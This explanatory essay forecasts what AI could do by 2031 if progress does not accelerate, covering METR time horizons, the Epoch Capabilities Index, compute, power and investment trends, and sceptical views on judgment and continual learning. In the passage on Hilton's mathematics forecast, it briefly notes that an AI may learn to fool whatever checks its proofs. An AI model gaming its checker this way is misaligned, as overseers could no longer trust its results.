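# What AI could do by the end of 2031 if progress does not accelerate

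## What the question means and how progress is measured

The question is what artificial intelligence (AI) could do by the end of 2031 if the yearly rate of progress stayed the same. Acceleration here means a rise in that rate. One much-discussed possibility is that AI systems could cause acceleration by doing more and more of the research that produces better AI systems. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, published by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, describes the strong form of that idea, in which many years of progress at the current rate shrink into months. In a constant-pace forecast, the forecaster assumes no acceleration and carries forward the rate measured over a stated past period.

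AI can keep improving even if progress does not accelerate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 AI models on a single capability scale and found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. Five years at that rate would add about 2.75 units, more than two and a half times the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023 and its GPT-5 of 2025.

Even a steady rate of progress requires fast-growing inputs. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, so each equal step up requires developers to multiply compute by the same factor. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year, which is worth some 0.3 units a year with compute held fixed. On the same fit,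 the other 0.25 units would require training compute to grow by a factor of about 4.4 a year. This split is very uncertain, since estimates of the yearly saving ranged from none to fiftyfold, but a constant-pace forecast assumes that inputs of this kind keep growing.

Progress can stay at a constant pace even if AI keeps helping with research. Researchers at AI companies already use AI tools, and the measured rate includes what those tools contribute. The rate rises only if that contribution grows enough to outweigh whatever is slowing progress down.

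### Benchmarks and saturation

Most measurements of AI progress start from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare systems. A benchmark might contain a few hundred math problems with known answers, or bugs in real programs, each with a test that passes once the bug is fixed.

Any one benchmark works only over a limited range of ability. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score zero on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, although the second was much better. Two strong models of recent years would both score close to full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of everyday language understanding, despite the gap between them. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Most benchmarks now saturate within a year or two, some within months.

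Long-run AI progress is hard to track because benchmarks saturate. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that researchers replace each beaten test with a harder one whose scores are not comparable with the old ones, which leaves no single trend line to extend. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, warns against reading a plateau near the top of a benchmark as a sign that AI itself has stalled, because a score that rises from 96% to 97% has almost no room left to improve. A high score may also be a poor guide to usefulness. Second Thoughts notes that by 2018 language models were beating people on a reading-comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

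Researchers have found two main ways around the problem. They can measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, or they can link many benchmarks statistically.

### The time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) expresses an AI system's ability as a time horizon. This is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the system completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

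METR's researchers began by timing how long people take to complete tasks. Their original suite held 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from one second to 30 hours. Spotting which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes eight hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, and the length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful ones. The researchers had to estimate the lengths of 21 tasks.

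The AI system then attempts every task several times as an agent, working over many steps and using tools such as a computer. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task, and METR now makes six. A program scores each run, and the researchers count it as a success or a failure. For graded tasks, they set the threshold for success at human performance.

Next they fit a curve of success against the logarithm of human time:

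p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit supplies h and β for each system. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of task length, going from one minute to two changes the bracket by as much as going from one hour to two.

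The 80% horizon is calculated from the same curve. The logistic function reaches 0.8 when its input is log 4, about 1.39, so the 80% point lies where log t = log h − 1.39/β. Kwa and colleagues measured a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025. They found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the ratio for o3 were five, its 80% horizon would be 22 minutes, β would be about 0.86, and its predicted chance of completing an eight-hour task would be 22%.

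The 50% horizon of successive leading models, plotted by release date, doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an AI works before it stops. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours, and someone who knows the project needs less time. When Kwa and colleagues compared the two groups on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. An AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes,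 and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Only connected work counts as one long task, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks.

A suite of timed tasks can saturate like any other benchmark. METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had human timings for only five of those 31. It now marks any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable, a limit that the strongest models had reached by May 2026.

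### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, puts models and benchmarks on one scale without timing anyone. Epoch AI likens it to chess ratings, where a player and a chess puzzle can be rated on the same scale. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is σ(α · (C − D)), so a model scores 50% where its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A statistical fit estimates all these numbers together from known scores. If several models have taken both an old, easy test and a new, hard one, their results show how far apart the two tests are in difficulty, so Epoch AI can compare a model that took only the first with a model that took only the second. Each benchmark needs its own slope because some cover a wider range of capability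 than others. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both test areas where almost any model is weak, have the same difficulty, but a model needs about 35 more ECI points to climb from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The zero and the size of a point are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

AI progress looks like a fairly straight line on this index, while time horizons curve upwards. Lewis argues that the two graphs show essentially the same picture on different axes. This is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate, made when the ECI was launched, that five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. A constant pace therefore means that each year the ECI rises by the same number of points and the time horizon doubles the same number of times. If the horizon grew by the same number of minutes each year,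 that would be a sharp slowdown.

Lewis goes further and denies that either scale measures capability in equal steps. A rise from 130 to 140 equals one from 140 to 150 only because of the curve Epoch AI chose, much as the spacing of IQ scores is set by convention. The objection seems right about the size of gains, so claims that one model was "twice the leap" of another call for caution. It matters less for the order of models, which hardly depends on the curve. Constant-pace forecasts are still workable if the forecaster names the scale and says which actual tasks a given level represents.

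### Why the reference period matters

"The present pace" depends on the reference period, the stretch of past dates over which a forecaster measures the rate. Changing that period can drastically change a five-year forecast, as METR's doubling times for the 50% horizon show.

| Models released since | Doubling time, 170-task suite | Doubling time, 228-task suite | Growth over five years at the 228-task rate |
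|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days* | about 630 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | about 16,000 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | about 1.5 million times |

*\*With older measurements for models from before 2023.*

A one-hour horizon that grew at the 2019 rate would reach about 630 hours after five years, or nearly four months of full-time work. At the rate since 2024, it would reach about 750 working years. No existing task suite could check such a figure, and tasks of that length are probably not meaningful for a single worker. The table also shows that the choice of tasks affects the result, since the same organisation, using the same method, got a noticeably faster trend after changing its suite.

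Researchers look for acceleration by comparing rates of progress before and after a possible break. Ho and colleagues found that the most likely break was in April 2024, with capability rising by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after, a ratio of 1.95. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared a single straight line with several faster curves and found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, around the time reasoning models arrived. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Someone who assumes "no acceleration" from 2026 onwards therefore still has to choose between the rate before the speed-up and the rate after it.

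The choice of baseline also affects claims of acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put Anthropic's rate of improvement at about double that of March 2024 to October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautioned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The ratio would be smaller against a faster baseline.

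### Four claims that forecasts mix up

The claim that AI can do a task, such as a programming job that would take a skilled person four hours, may mean that a system did it once, scores well on a benchmark, does it reliably, or is widely used for it. These milestones can be years apart, and much of the disagreement about AI forecasts comes from people having different ones in mind.

AI systems did such a job at least once by early 2025. Kwa and colleagues recorded Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 completing some tasks that took people more than four hours. This shows that AI can do such a job, and for some purposes one success is enough. For example, a mathematical theorem needs only one correct proof.

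A benchmark result at that length came in December 2025, when METR measured a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The result covers a range of tasks, so it is better evidence than a few successes. But these tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most office work lacks.

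The same model's horizon fell to 27 minutes at an 80% success rate. An employer who could not check the work would care more about the 27 minutes than about the five hours, and might want a success rate well above 80%. METR publishes no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

AI systems can come into wide use before they are reliable on long tasks. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, and that users of its own coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. People can give agents short pieces of work and correct the results, so these figures do not show that agents finish four-hour jobs alone. A reliable system may also have few users because of its price, the law or habit.

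### What makes a forecast scorable

People can check a forecast later only if it gives a probability, a date and resolution criteria (written rules for deciding whether the event happened). "AI will soon write software by itself" has none of these, and someone could defend it with any of the four kinds of evidence above.

Kwa and colleagues came closer to a scorable forecast. They extended their trend and got a 50% horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A scorable version might give a 70% probability that METR will have published a 50% horizon of at least 167 hours for some AI system by December 31, 2031. It would also have to specify which suite counts, how many tasks of that length the suite must contain, and what happens if METR stops publishing. The last provision matters because readings are reliable only up to 16 hours, so AI could pass the 167-hour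 mark before anyone had a test long enough to show it.

The probability lets others score how close the forecast came to the outcome. A common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 70% gets 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while one who said 95% gets 0.0025 if it happens and about 0.90 if it does not. A single outcome is weak evidence of skill, since events with a 30% chance happen often, so judging a forecaster takes many resolved questions.

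## The case that the present pace is enough

On this view, AI could become far more capable by about 2031 even if progress doesn't speed up, because steady growth compounds. Developers have multiplied the compute in their largest training runs four- or fivefold every year, and five more years at the lower rate would multiply it by about a thousand. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* finds that "if today's trends continue, they will lead to extreme outcomes." Benjamin Todd goes further in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours published in March 2025 and updated in October 2026. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than people, and writes that "simply extrapolating existing trends 1–5 years ahead could get us there."

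### Epoch AI's projections for 2030

The most detailed forecast of this kind is Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, published in September 2025. *AI in 2030* treats compute as the main driver of progress, and argues that better algorithms matter chiefly because they let developers make good use of more compute. It therefore extrapolates the past growth of compute, and of everything developers need to supply it, and estimates what AI systems trained at that scale could do.

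| Input | Growth per year | Projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training run | 4–5 times | 10^29 operations, about 1,000 times the 2025 level |
| Cost of training a leading model | 2–3 times | Billions of dollars per model, on hardware worth hundreds of billions |
| Text used to train a language model | 2.7 times | Possibly all the text that people have made public |
| Installed AI computing capacity | 2.3 times | Equal to 600 million of Nvidia's H100 chips |
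| Power for the largest training run | 2.1 times | About 10 gigawatts |

The largest computing cluster of 2020 would have taken more than 3,000 years to perform 10^29 operations. Epoch AI compares the increase in compute to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. GPT-2 could just about stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs.

The researchers thought investment was the greatest uncertainty. AI developers' revenue had been roughly tripling each year, and at that rate it would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, enough to justify the spending. They estimated that if AI doubled output on a tenth of the tasks people can do remotely, GDP would rise by 1–2%. Companies' existing plans covered growth until about 2028.

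Data looked like a smaller problem. Developers could use up the public stock of human-written text by around 2027, but images, audio and video might increase the usable stock tenfold, and AI systems can produce training data wherever a program can check their answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, seems to have turned tens of millions of tokens (word fragments) of human-made problems into trillions of tokens of training material for its R1 model. Supplying 10 gigawatts of power would be hard, since almost no single power plant produces that much, but developers can split a training run between several sites and add off-grid power from gas generators or from solar panels with batteries.

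Epoch AI considered three kinds of event most likely to break the trend: a loss of investor confidence or tight government regulation, a shortage of chips or power, and AI taking over enough AI research to speed up progress. It was less worried that companies would stop enlarging training runs and use their compute to run models instead, because a developer can often trade one for the other. In its example, a company that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for running its models could get the same results with 10 units for each, so neglecting training would be wasteful. Epoch AI also found little sign that training was "hitting a wall". GPT-4.5, one of the first models to use much more training compute than GPT-4, improved on science and mathematics tests by about as much as the older trend implied.

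In software, Epoch AI expected this compute to let AI solve SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from GitHub, in 2026. RE-Bench, whose research engineering problems take people about eight hours, would follow in 2027. By 2030, agents would fix bugs, add features and solve difficult but well-defined scientific programming problems on their own. It was less clear whether they could handle open-ended projects, such as building a new database from broad requirements, because no benchmark covered such work thoroughly.

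In mathematics, the researchers thought AI might solve FrontierMath as early as 2027. Such a system would help mathematicians much as coding assistants helped programmers in 2025, by sketching arguments, finding relevant results and turning proofs into a form a computer can check. The researchers thought AI could plausibly prove substantial results by itself before 2030, but gave no specific date. This forecast was too cautious, as 80,000 Hours reports that AI solved hundreds of important open problems in October 2026.

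Epoch AI presented its forecast as a minimum. It covered only tasks on which AI had already begun to improve, and the researchers declined to say when AI would match people at every cognitive task.

### How to extrapolate a benchmark

To turn past scores into forecasts, Epoch AI used an S-shaped curve. It is the same logistic function σ that METR fits to its task lengths, with the date in place of the length. The researchers kept only scores from models that were plausibly the best when they came out. They rescaled the scores so that random guessing counted as 0 and a perfect result as 1, and then fitted

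p = σ(a + b · t)

Here p is the rescaled score, t is the date, and a and b set the position and steepness of the curve. The fit uses no information about compute, data or methods.

The curve becomes a straight line if a forecaster plots the log-odds of the score, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of the score. FrontierMath is a convenient example because its answers are hard to guess, so the rescaling for guesses makes almost no difference. A model that scores 2% has odds of 1:49 on a typical problem, and one that scores 4% has odds of 1:24, so the log-odds rise by 0.71, from −3.89 to −3.18. Between 10% and 20%, the odds rise from 1:9 to 1:4 and the log-odds rise by 0.81. The odds slightly more than double in both cases. The step from 2% to 4% is therefore almost nine-tenths as large as the step from 10% to 20%, although it looks a fifth as large on an ordinary chart. The same 0.71 would take a model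 from 50% to 67%.

A full forecast works the same way. OpenAI announced a FrontierMath score of 25% for o3 in December 2024. Suppose a forecaster counts 95% as solved and expects that score at the end of 2027, the earliest year Epoch AI named. The log-odds must rise from −1.10 to 2.94 in three years, or about 1.35 a year. Yearly steps of that size give 56% at the end of 2025, 83% at the end of 2026 and 95% at the end of 2027. The yearly gain shrinks from 31 percentage points to 12, even though the assumed pace in log-odds stays constant.

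The method is weakest at the two ends of the scale. On a test of 50 problems, the difference between 2% and 4% is one problem, so one lucky answer can look like a large improvement. At the top, the result depends on what counts as a perfect score. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns 25% and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. The rescaled log-odds rose by 0.39 if a perfect score is 100%, but by 0.83 if it is really 93.5%, which makes the apparent slowdown much milder.

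A score of zero has no finite log-odds, so the method cannot be used for tasks that AI cannot yet do. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that forecasters who rely on extrapolation therefore expect too little of AI. The computer scientist Andrew Ng's 2016 table of the main things AI could do at the time did not include answering questions, programming or mathematics.

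For such tasks Erdil prefers to reason from the human brain, which shows that some learning algorithm can do them. Nobody knows how much compute researchers must use to find an equally good algorithm. Erdil assumed the answer lay somewhere between the total used so far, which might be as high as 10^30 operations, and 10^45, a physical upper limit on what evolution could have used. That range spans 15 powers of ten. If each is equally likely and the total compute used grows a thousandfold by 2030, researchers cover three of the 15, which gives a 20% chance. Erdil halved this to 10% to allow for errors in the model. The result depends heavily on the "equally likely" assumption, but it shows how someone could give human-level AI by 2030 a real chance without assuming any acceleration.

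### Superhuman mathematics without automated research

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center who had worked on an early mathematics benchmark, made a narrower forecast in 2025. He argued in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* that AI might be vastly superhuman at mathematics for several years in the late 2020s or early 2030s while still doing worse than people at most white-collar jobs. The forecast deliberately leaves out feedback from AI doing AI research.

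"Vastly superhuman" here means that an AI given a problem returns a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours, provided that a human mathematician could have found an informal version in about ten years.

Hilton's main reason is that computers can check mathematics. A problem can have a single correct answer, and a formal proof is either valid or invalid. In other fields where a program could easily judge success, such as board games and video games, researchers built superhuman systems with relatively little effort. Progress had also been very fast. In four years, AI had gone from struggling with grade-school problems to winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

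Hilton also thought the remaining obstacles were manageable. To go beyond human ability, a system needs to learn from new problems as well as solutions that people have written. These problems must be varied enough to cover the mathematics people care about, and they must rise gradually in difficulty. The system also needs a dependable way to translate ordinary mathematical language into formal statements, because otherwise it may learn to fool whatever is checking its work. Hilton regarded this translation as essentially a coding problem, not far beyond the models of 2025.

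Office work lacks these advantages. It is hard to tell quickly whether someone has managed a small business well, and AI had improved more slowly at tasks of that kind. Training AI on them may require feedback that takes months to arrive, and companies might need several years to build ways to collect it. Hilton thought a lag of two to five years or more was quite plausible. He also used revenue as a rough check. AI companies earned about 0.01% of world GDP in 2025, and OpenAI's projections implied tenfold growth in four years. Another tenfold rise over the next four years would bring revenue to only 1% of world GDP by 2033.

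Replying to Hilton's post, one reader suspected that AI companies were training models to check informal proofs reliably. The reader thought that if this worked, it would carry over to software and other fields, making AI less lopsided than Hilton expected. Hilton agreed that formal proofs had probably not driven the Olympiad results, but doubted that informal checking would remain reliable once the proofs went beyond human ability. The same reader said the forecast might depend heavily on leaving out feedback, since an AI that good at checkable tasks would also speed up AI research. This seems right to me as a criticism of the forecast's likelihood, though not of its logic, because AI might reach superhuman mathematics without acceleration but could then easily speed up progress.

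By 2026, Hilton thought he had if anything underestimated the pace, and that AI would probably be superhuman at proving theorems before the end of the decade. The famous results of 2026 support the mathematical half of the forecast. They do not yet meet Hilton's definition, which requires an answer within hours to almost any problem within human reach. It is also hard to tell from a list of solved problems how many others the same systems failed to solve.

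Two Epoch AI researchers, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman, made similar predictions in a conversation about the next 15 years, recorded in 2025 after the release of xAI's Grok 4. Sevilla thought it most likely that by 2030 AI would have done most of the work on one famous problem in mathematics or physics, with mathematicians pointing it in the right direction. Edelman went further, saying "I would not be that surprised to see the Riemann hypothesis solved by AI" within five years. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed.

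### Todd's four drivers

Todd's case depends less on any one field than Hilton's does. 80,000 Hours attributes recent progress to larger base models, reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason, longer thinking time, and software that lets models carry out tasks in many steps.

Developers create a base model by pretraining a network to predict text from a vast collection. Todd estimates that training compute has grown fourfold a year and that better algorithms have made each unit of compute three times as effective each year. Together, "effective" compute has grown twelvefold a year. Over five years, that rate multiplies it by about 250,000, close to Todd's estimate that by around 2028 developers could train a model with 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4. The gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4 was about as large. The 2028 model might cost $10 billion to train, while leading AI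 models already bring in more than $100 billion a year.

Reinforcement learning starts from a base model and a problem with a checkable answer. The model writes out a chain of reasoning, and if the answer is correct, the developer adjusts the model to make similar reasoning more likely. Correct solutions can then help train the next model, which solves harder problems and produces more solutions to train on. OpenAI used this approach to create o1 in 2024. On a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4 had done only slightly better than guessing, while o1 scored 70%, about the same as people with PhDs in the relevant fields.

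Models can also do better by thinking for longer. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on coding problems kept rising as it spent up to 100 times longer on them. Agent software, often called scaffolding, lets a model apply its reasoning to a long task, for example by using tools and keeping track of what it has done.

Todd expects all four drivers to last until at least 2028, but one of them, reinforcement learning, can no longer expand as quickly as it did. In 2024 it used a tiny share of training compute, so developers could scale it up very quickly. It now uses more than half, so it can grow only about as fast as training compute as a whole.

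New sources of progress may make up for this, as they have before. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported how well the company's base models predict text. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figures barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time therefore came from reasoning and other training done after the base model was built. Base models then began to improve quickly again in 2026. OpenAI credits this mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The overall trend can thus stay smooth while its sources change greatly, which is some reason to trust the trend more than any single source.

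### Whether the inputs can keep growing

The main objection is that spending, chips and power can't keep growing at these rates for long. Todd largely agrees. 80,000 Hours expects bottlenecks from around 2030, after which either AI is capable enough to sustain its own progress or progress slows significantly. Because this forecast ends in 2031 and excludes acceleration, the slowdown is the relevant possibility.

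Chip supply has held up so far. *AI in 2030* assumed that installed capacity would grow 2.3 times a year. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of later Epoch AI data, put growth since 2022 at 3.3 times a year. But Epoch AI found in late 2026 that growth in the capacity added each quarter had slowed, from roughly six times a year in 2023 to about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Signs of a further slowdown were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between generations of chips.

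Even the lower rate is close to what the 2025 projection needed. If it continued, the chips sold in 2031 would have almost 100 times the computing power of those sold in 2026. But training compute has been growing faster than chip supply, at about five times a year since 2020 by Epoch AI's estimate. This was possible because a leading training run in 2025 used only about 2.5% of the world's AI capacity. If capacity grows 2.3 times a year, a run of the same length with 1,000 times the compute of the 2025 run would use about 39% of it in 2030. After that, training compute could not keep growing faster than chip supply for much longer.

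The slowdown may come earlier. Edelman expected growth in training compute to fall to between 2.5 and 3 times a year, because developers had little reason to keep lengthening their training runs. A company that starts a run later can use better chips and methods, and a model that takes many months to train reaches customers late.

Whether training runs grow five times or 2.5 times a year, they would reach the scale that Epoch AI projected for 2030, 10^29 operations, before the end of 2031. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Counting from its release in July 2025, the faster rate would bring a run of 10^29 operations in late 2028, and the slower rate would bring one in spring 2031. The slower rate would leave hardly any time to build on that scale by the end of 2031.

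Money looks like a tighter limit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. From then on, they would need to borrow, sell shares or earn much more. If AI revenue of $100 billion a year kept tripling annually for five more years, it would reach about $24 trillion, which is hard to believe. If it doubled each year, it would still reach $3.2 trillion. Spending on AI will therefore probably grow more slowly between 2028 and 2031 than before, unless AI starts to replace a large share of human work.

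Companies have evidently found power for AI faster than the lower estimate in *AI in 2030* assumed. It projected that AI would use 1.2% of the world's electricity in 2030, an average of about 36 gigawatts, with a higher estimate of 2.4%, or about 73 gigawatts. By July 2026, according to Epoch AI, AI was drawing tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state. Each further doubling means adding the demand of at least another large state. Individual sites have kept pace so far, and Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

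### If algorithms matter more than compute

A statement from Anthropic is evidence against a tight link between these limits and AI's abilities. On December 4, 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, less than a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model. Kaplan added that outside estimates of the compute behind Claude models had usually been too high.

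If Kaplan is right, Epoch AI's premise in 2025 overstated how much compute contributes to progress, and a shortage of chips or money would slow progress less than its projections imply. Under the split that Ho and colleagues estimated, the yearly gain would fall from 0.55 units to about 0.45, or 83% of the present pace, if training compute grew 2.5 times a year instead of 4.4. It would fall to 0.30 units, a little over half the present pace, if compute stopped growing. Kaplan's account suggests that the share from algorithms may be even larger than Ho and colleagues estimated.

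These sums assume that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate with less compute, which is doubtful. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and Kaplan still called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If chip supply slows after 2028, algorithms may improve more slowly too, probably after some delay.

On Kaplan's account, the years from 2028 to 2031 are also harder to forecast. Researchers can count chips, power plants and dollars, and some of the spending for 2028 is already in company plans. But they have to infer algorithmic progress from its results, and their estimates vary widely. The case for a constant pace therefore seems fairly strong until about 2028. After that, it depends on researchers continuing to find better methods at a rate nobody has measured well.

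## The case that progress will be slower or narrower

Sceptics give several reasons for expecting less than the trends suggest, and someone can accept one without the others. Some think AI is improving mainly at tasks a computer can mark. Others think it lacks an ability people use at work every day, or that the methods behind recent progress will stop producing gains. Still others expect AI to keep improving but think companies will need decades to make good use of it. This last claim is about AI's effects, so it could be true even if AI could do almost anything by the end of 2031.

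### Checkable tasks and judgment

Developers train reasoning models on problems whose answers can be checked, so AI should improve fastest on such problems. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), notes that the gains from this training seem to spread to other tasks less than the gains from pretraining did. If that continues, AI could stay limited to fields such as mathematics and structured coding, where correct answers are plentiful and easy to recognise.

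The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a broader version of the argument in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. He expects AI to keep getting better at technical skills, because people can usually verify the results, but he doubts that this will replace whole jobs. A software engineer has to decide what to build, write the code, and deliver it, which includes testing it, fitting it into a customer's systems and answering for it when it fails. Writing code was perhaps a third of the work, and Narayanan thinks it is the only part that AI is shrinking. If so, an AI that wrote code instantly would make an engineer only 1.5 times as productive.

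The same split may apply to AI research. According to Turing Post, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thinks leading labs are already trying to run experiments with as little involvement from researchers as possible. In his view, researchers can still contribute ideas but should not carry out each one by hand.

Creativity is Narayanan's main example of work that nobody knows how to grade. He suggests that people think with very compact concepts, and that they can improve their picture of a problem while working on it, for instance by sleeping on it. Language models are much better than people at storing and retrieving patterns, which may hide their weakness at creative work in studies that compare the two. He calls these ideas hypotheses, but says models seem "nowhere close" to the moments of insight in which a scientist connects two unrelated fields. His team is testing this by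 giving agents a few thousand dollars and a research problem that human researchers have solved but not yet published. Those researchers can judge the agents' work, and the agents can't look up the answer.

Mathematics has produced the clearest failed prediction. In August 2026, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* described AI models as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians." On September 8, OpenAI announced that 10,000 of its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The agents showed that the equations for fluid flow can sometimes "blow up." The August claim has held up better for the parts of a mathematician's job other than solving problems. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* reports that Noam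 Brown of OpenAI said the company's Astra model was not building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting new conjectures.

None of this shows that AI will soon be good at managing a project or advising a client. These sceptics should expect rapid progress in mathematics, because it is among the easiest subjects to check. But that progress does weaken the link Narayanan draws between creativity and tasks that nobody can check. Finding a proof may take great creativity even though a computer can check it easily, so AI might do creative work wherever people can verify the product. Narayanan had already allowed for exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics.

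### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, became more cautious after trying to use AI in his own work. By June 2025, he had probably spent more than a hundred hours building small tools to tidy up transcripts, choose clips to post online and help write essays (Patel, 2025). He rated the results five out of ten, even though these are short language tasks that should suit a language model perfectly.

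Patel says this is because the models never got better at his particular job. They might start out better than an average person, but a human editor would improve with practice and feedback. Researchers call this ability to keep building knowledge and skill "continual learning."

According to a summary of *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small company's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent general manager. He gave the same odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work on the job as easily as people do.

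*What are we scaling?* (Patel, December 2025) drew further evidence from AI companies' spending. The companies were paying other firms to build practice environments that teach models separate skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel argued that this effort is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. He expected human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years, or until sometime between late 2030 and late 2035.

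Companies' spending on practice environments suggests only that they don't expect continual learning within months. A company that expects it in three years could still buy the environments because they make its current models more useful.

Developers also have partial substitutes. Hobbs and colleagues note that some models can take in as much text as eight novels at once, although they lose it when the session ends. A model can also keep notes in a database, and its developer can train it further on new data. The OECD paper suggests that if progress continues at its present pace, these methods could let AI learn on the job to some extent by 2030. But they might also work badly, leaving AI that is good at long tasks only when it doesn't have to remember anything new.

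*Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, makes the more practical objection that once the technology is good enough and a user has worked out how to make AI do a task, the problem is solved for good. This argument is more convincing for a task that stays the same, such as cleaning up transcripts, than for a job in which clients and colleagues keep changing.

The dates of Patel's two forecasts have not yet arrived. His basic observation still seemed to hold in July 2026, when Narayanan said that AI systems could not improve their understanding of a problem by coming back to it the next day. Narayanan had expected researchers in continual learning to be working on this, but found that they mostly tried to stop models from forgetting old skills.

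AI has advanced a long way without continual learning. METR's 50% time horizon rose from about two hours for GPT-5 to at least 16 hours by May 2026. This is only weak evidence against Patel's argument, because METR's tasks need little background knowledge. The mathematical results are also weak evidence, because an AI can finish a proof without learning how a particular office works.

### From invention to everyday use

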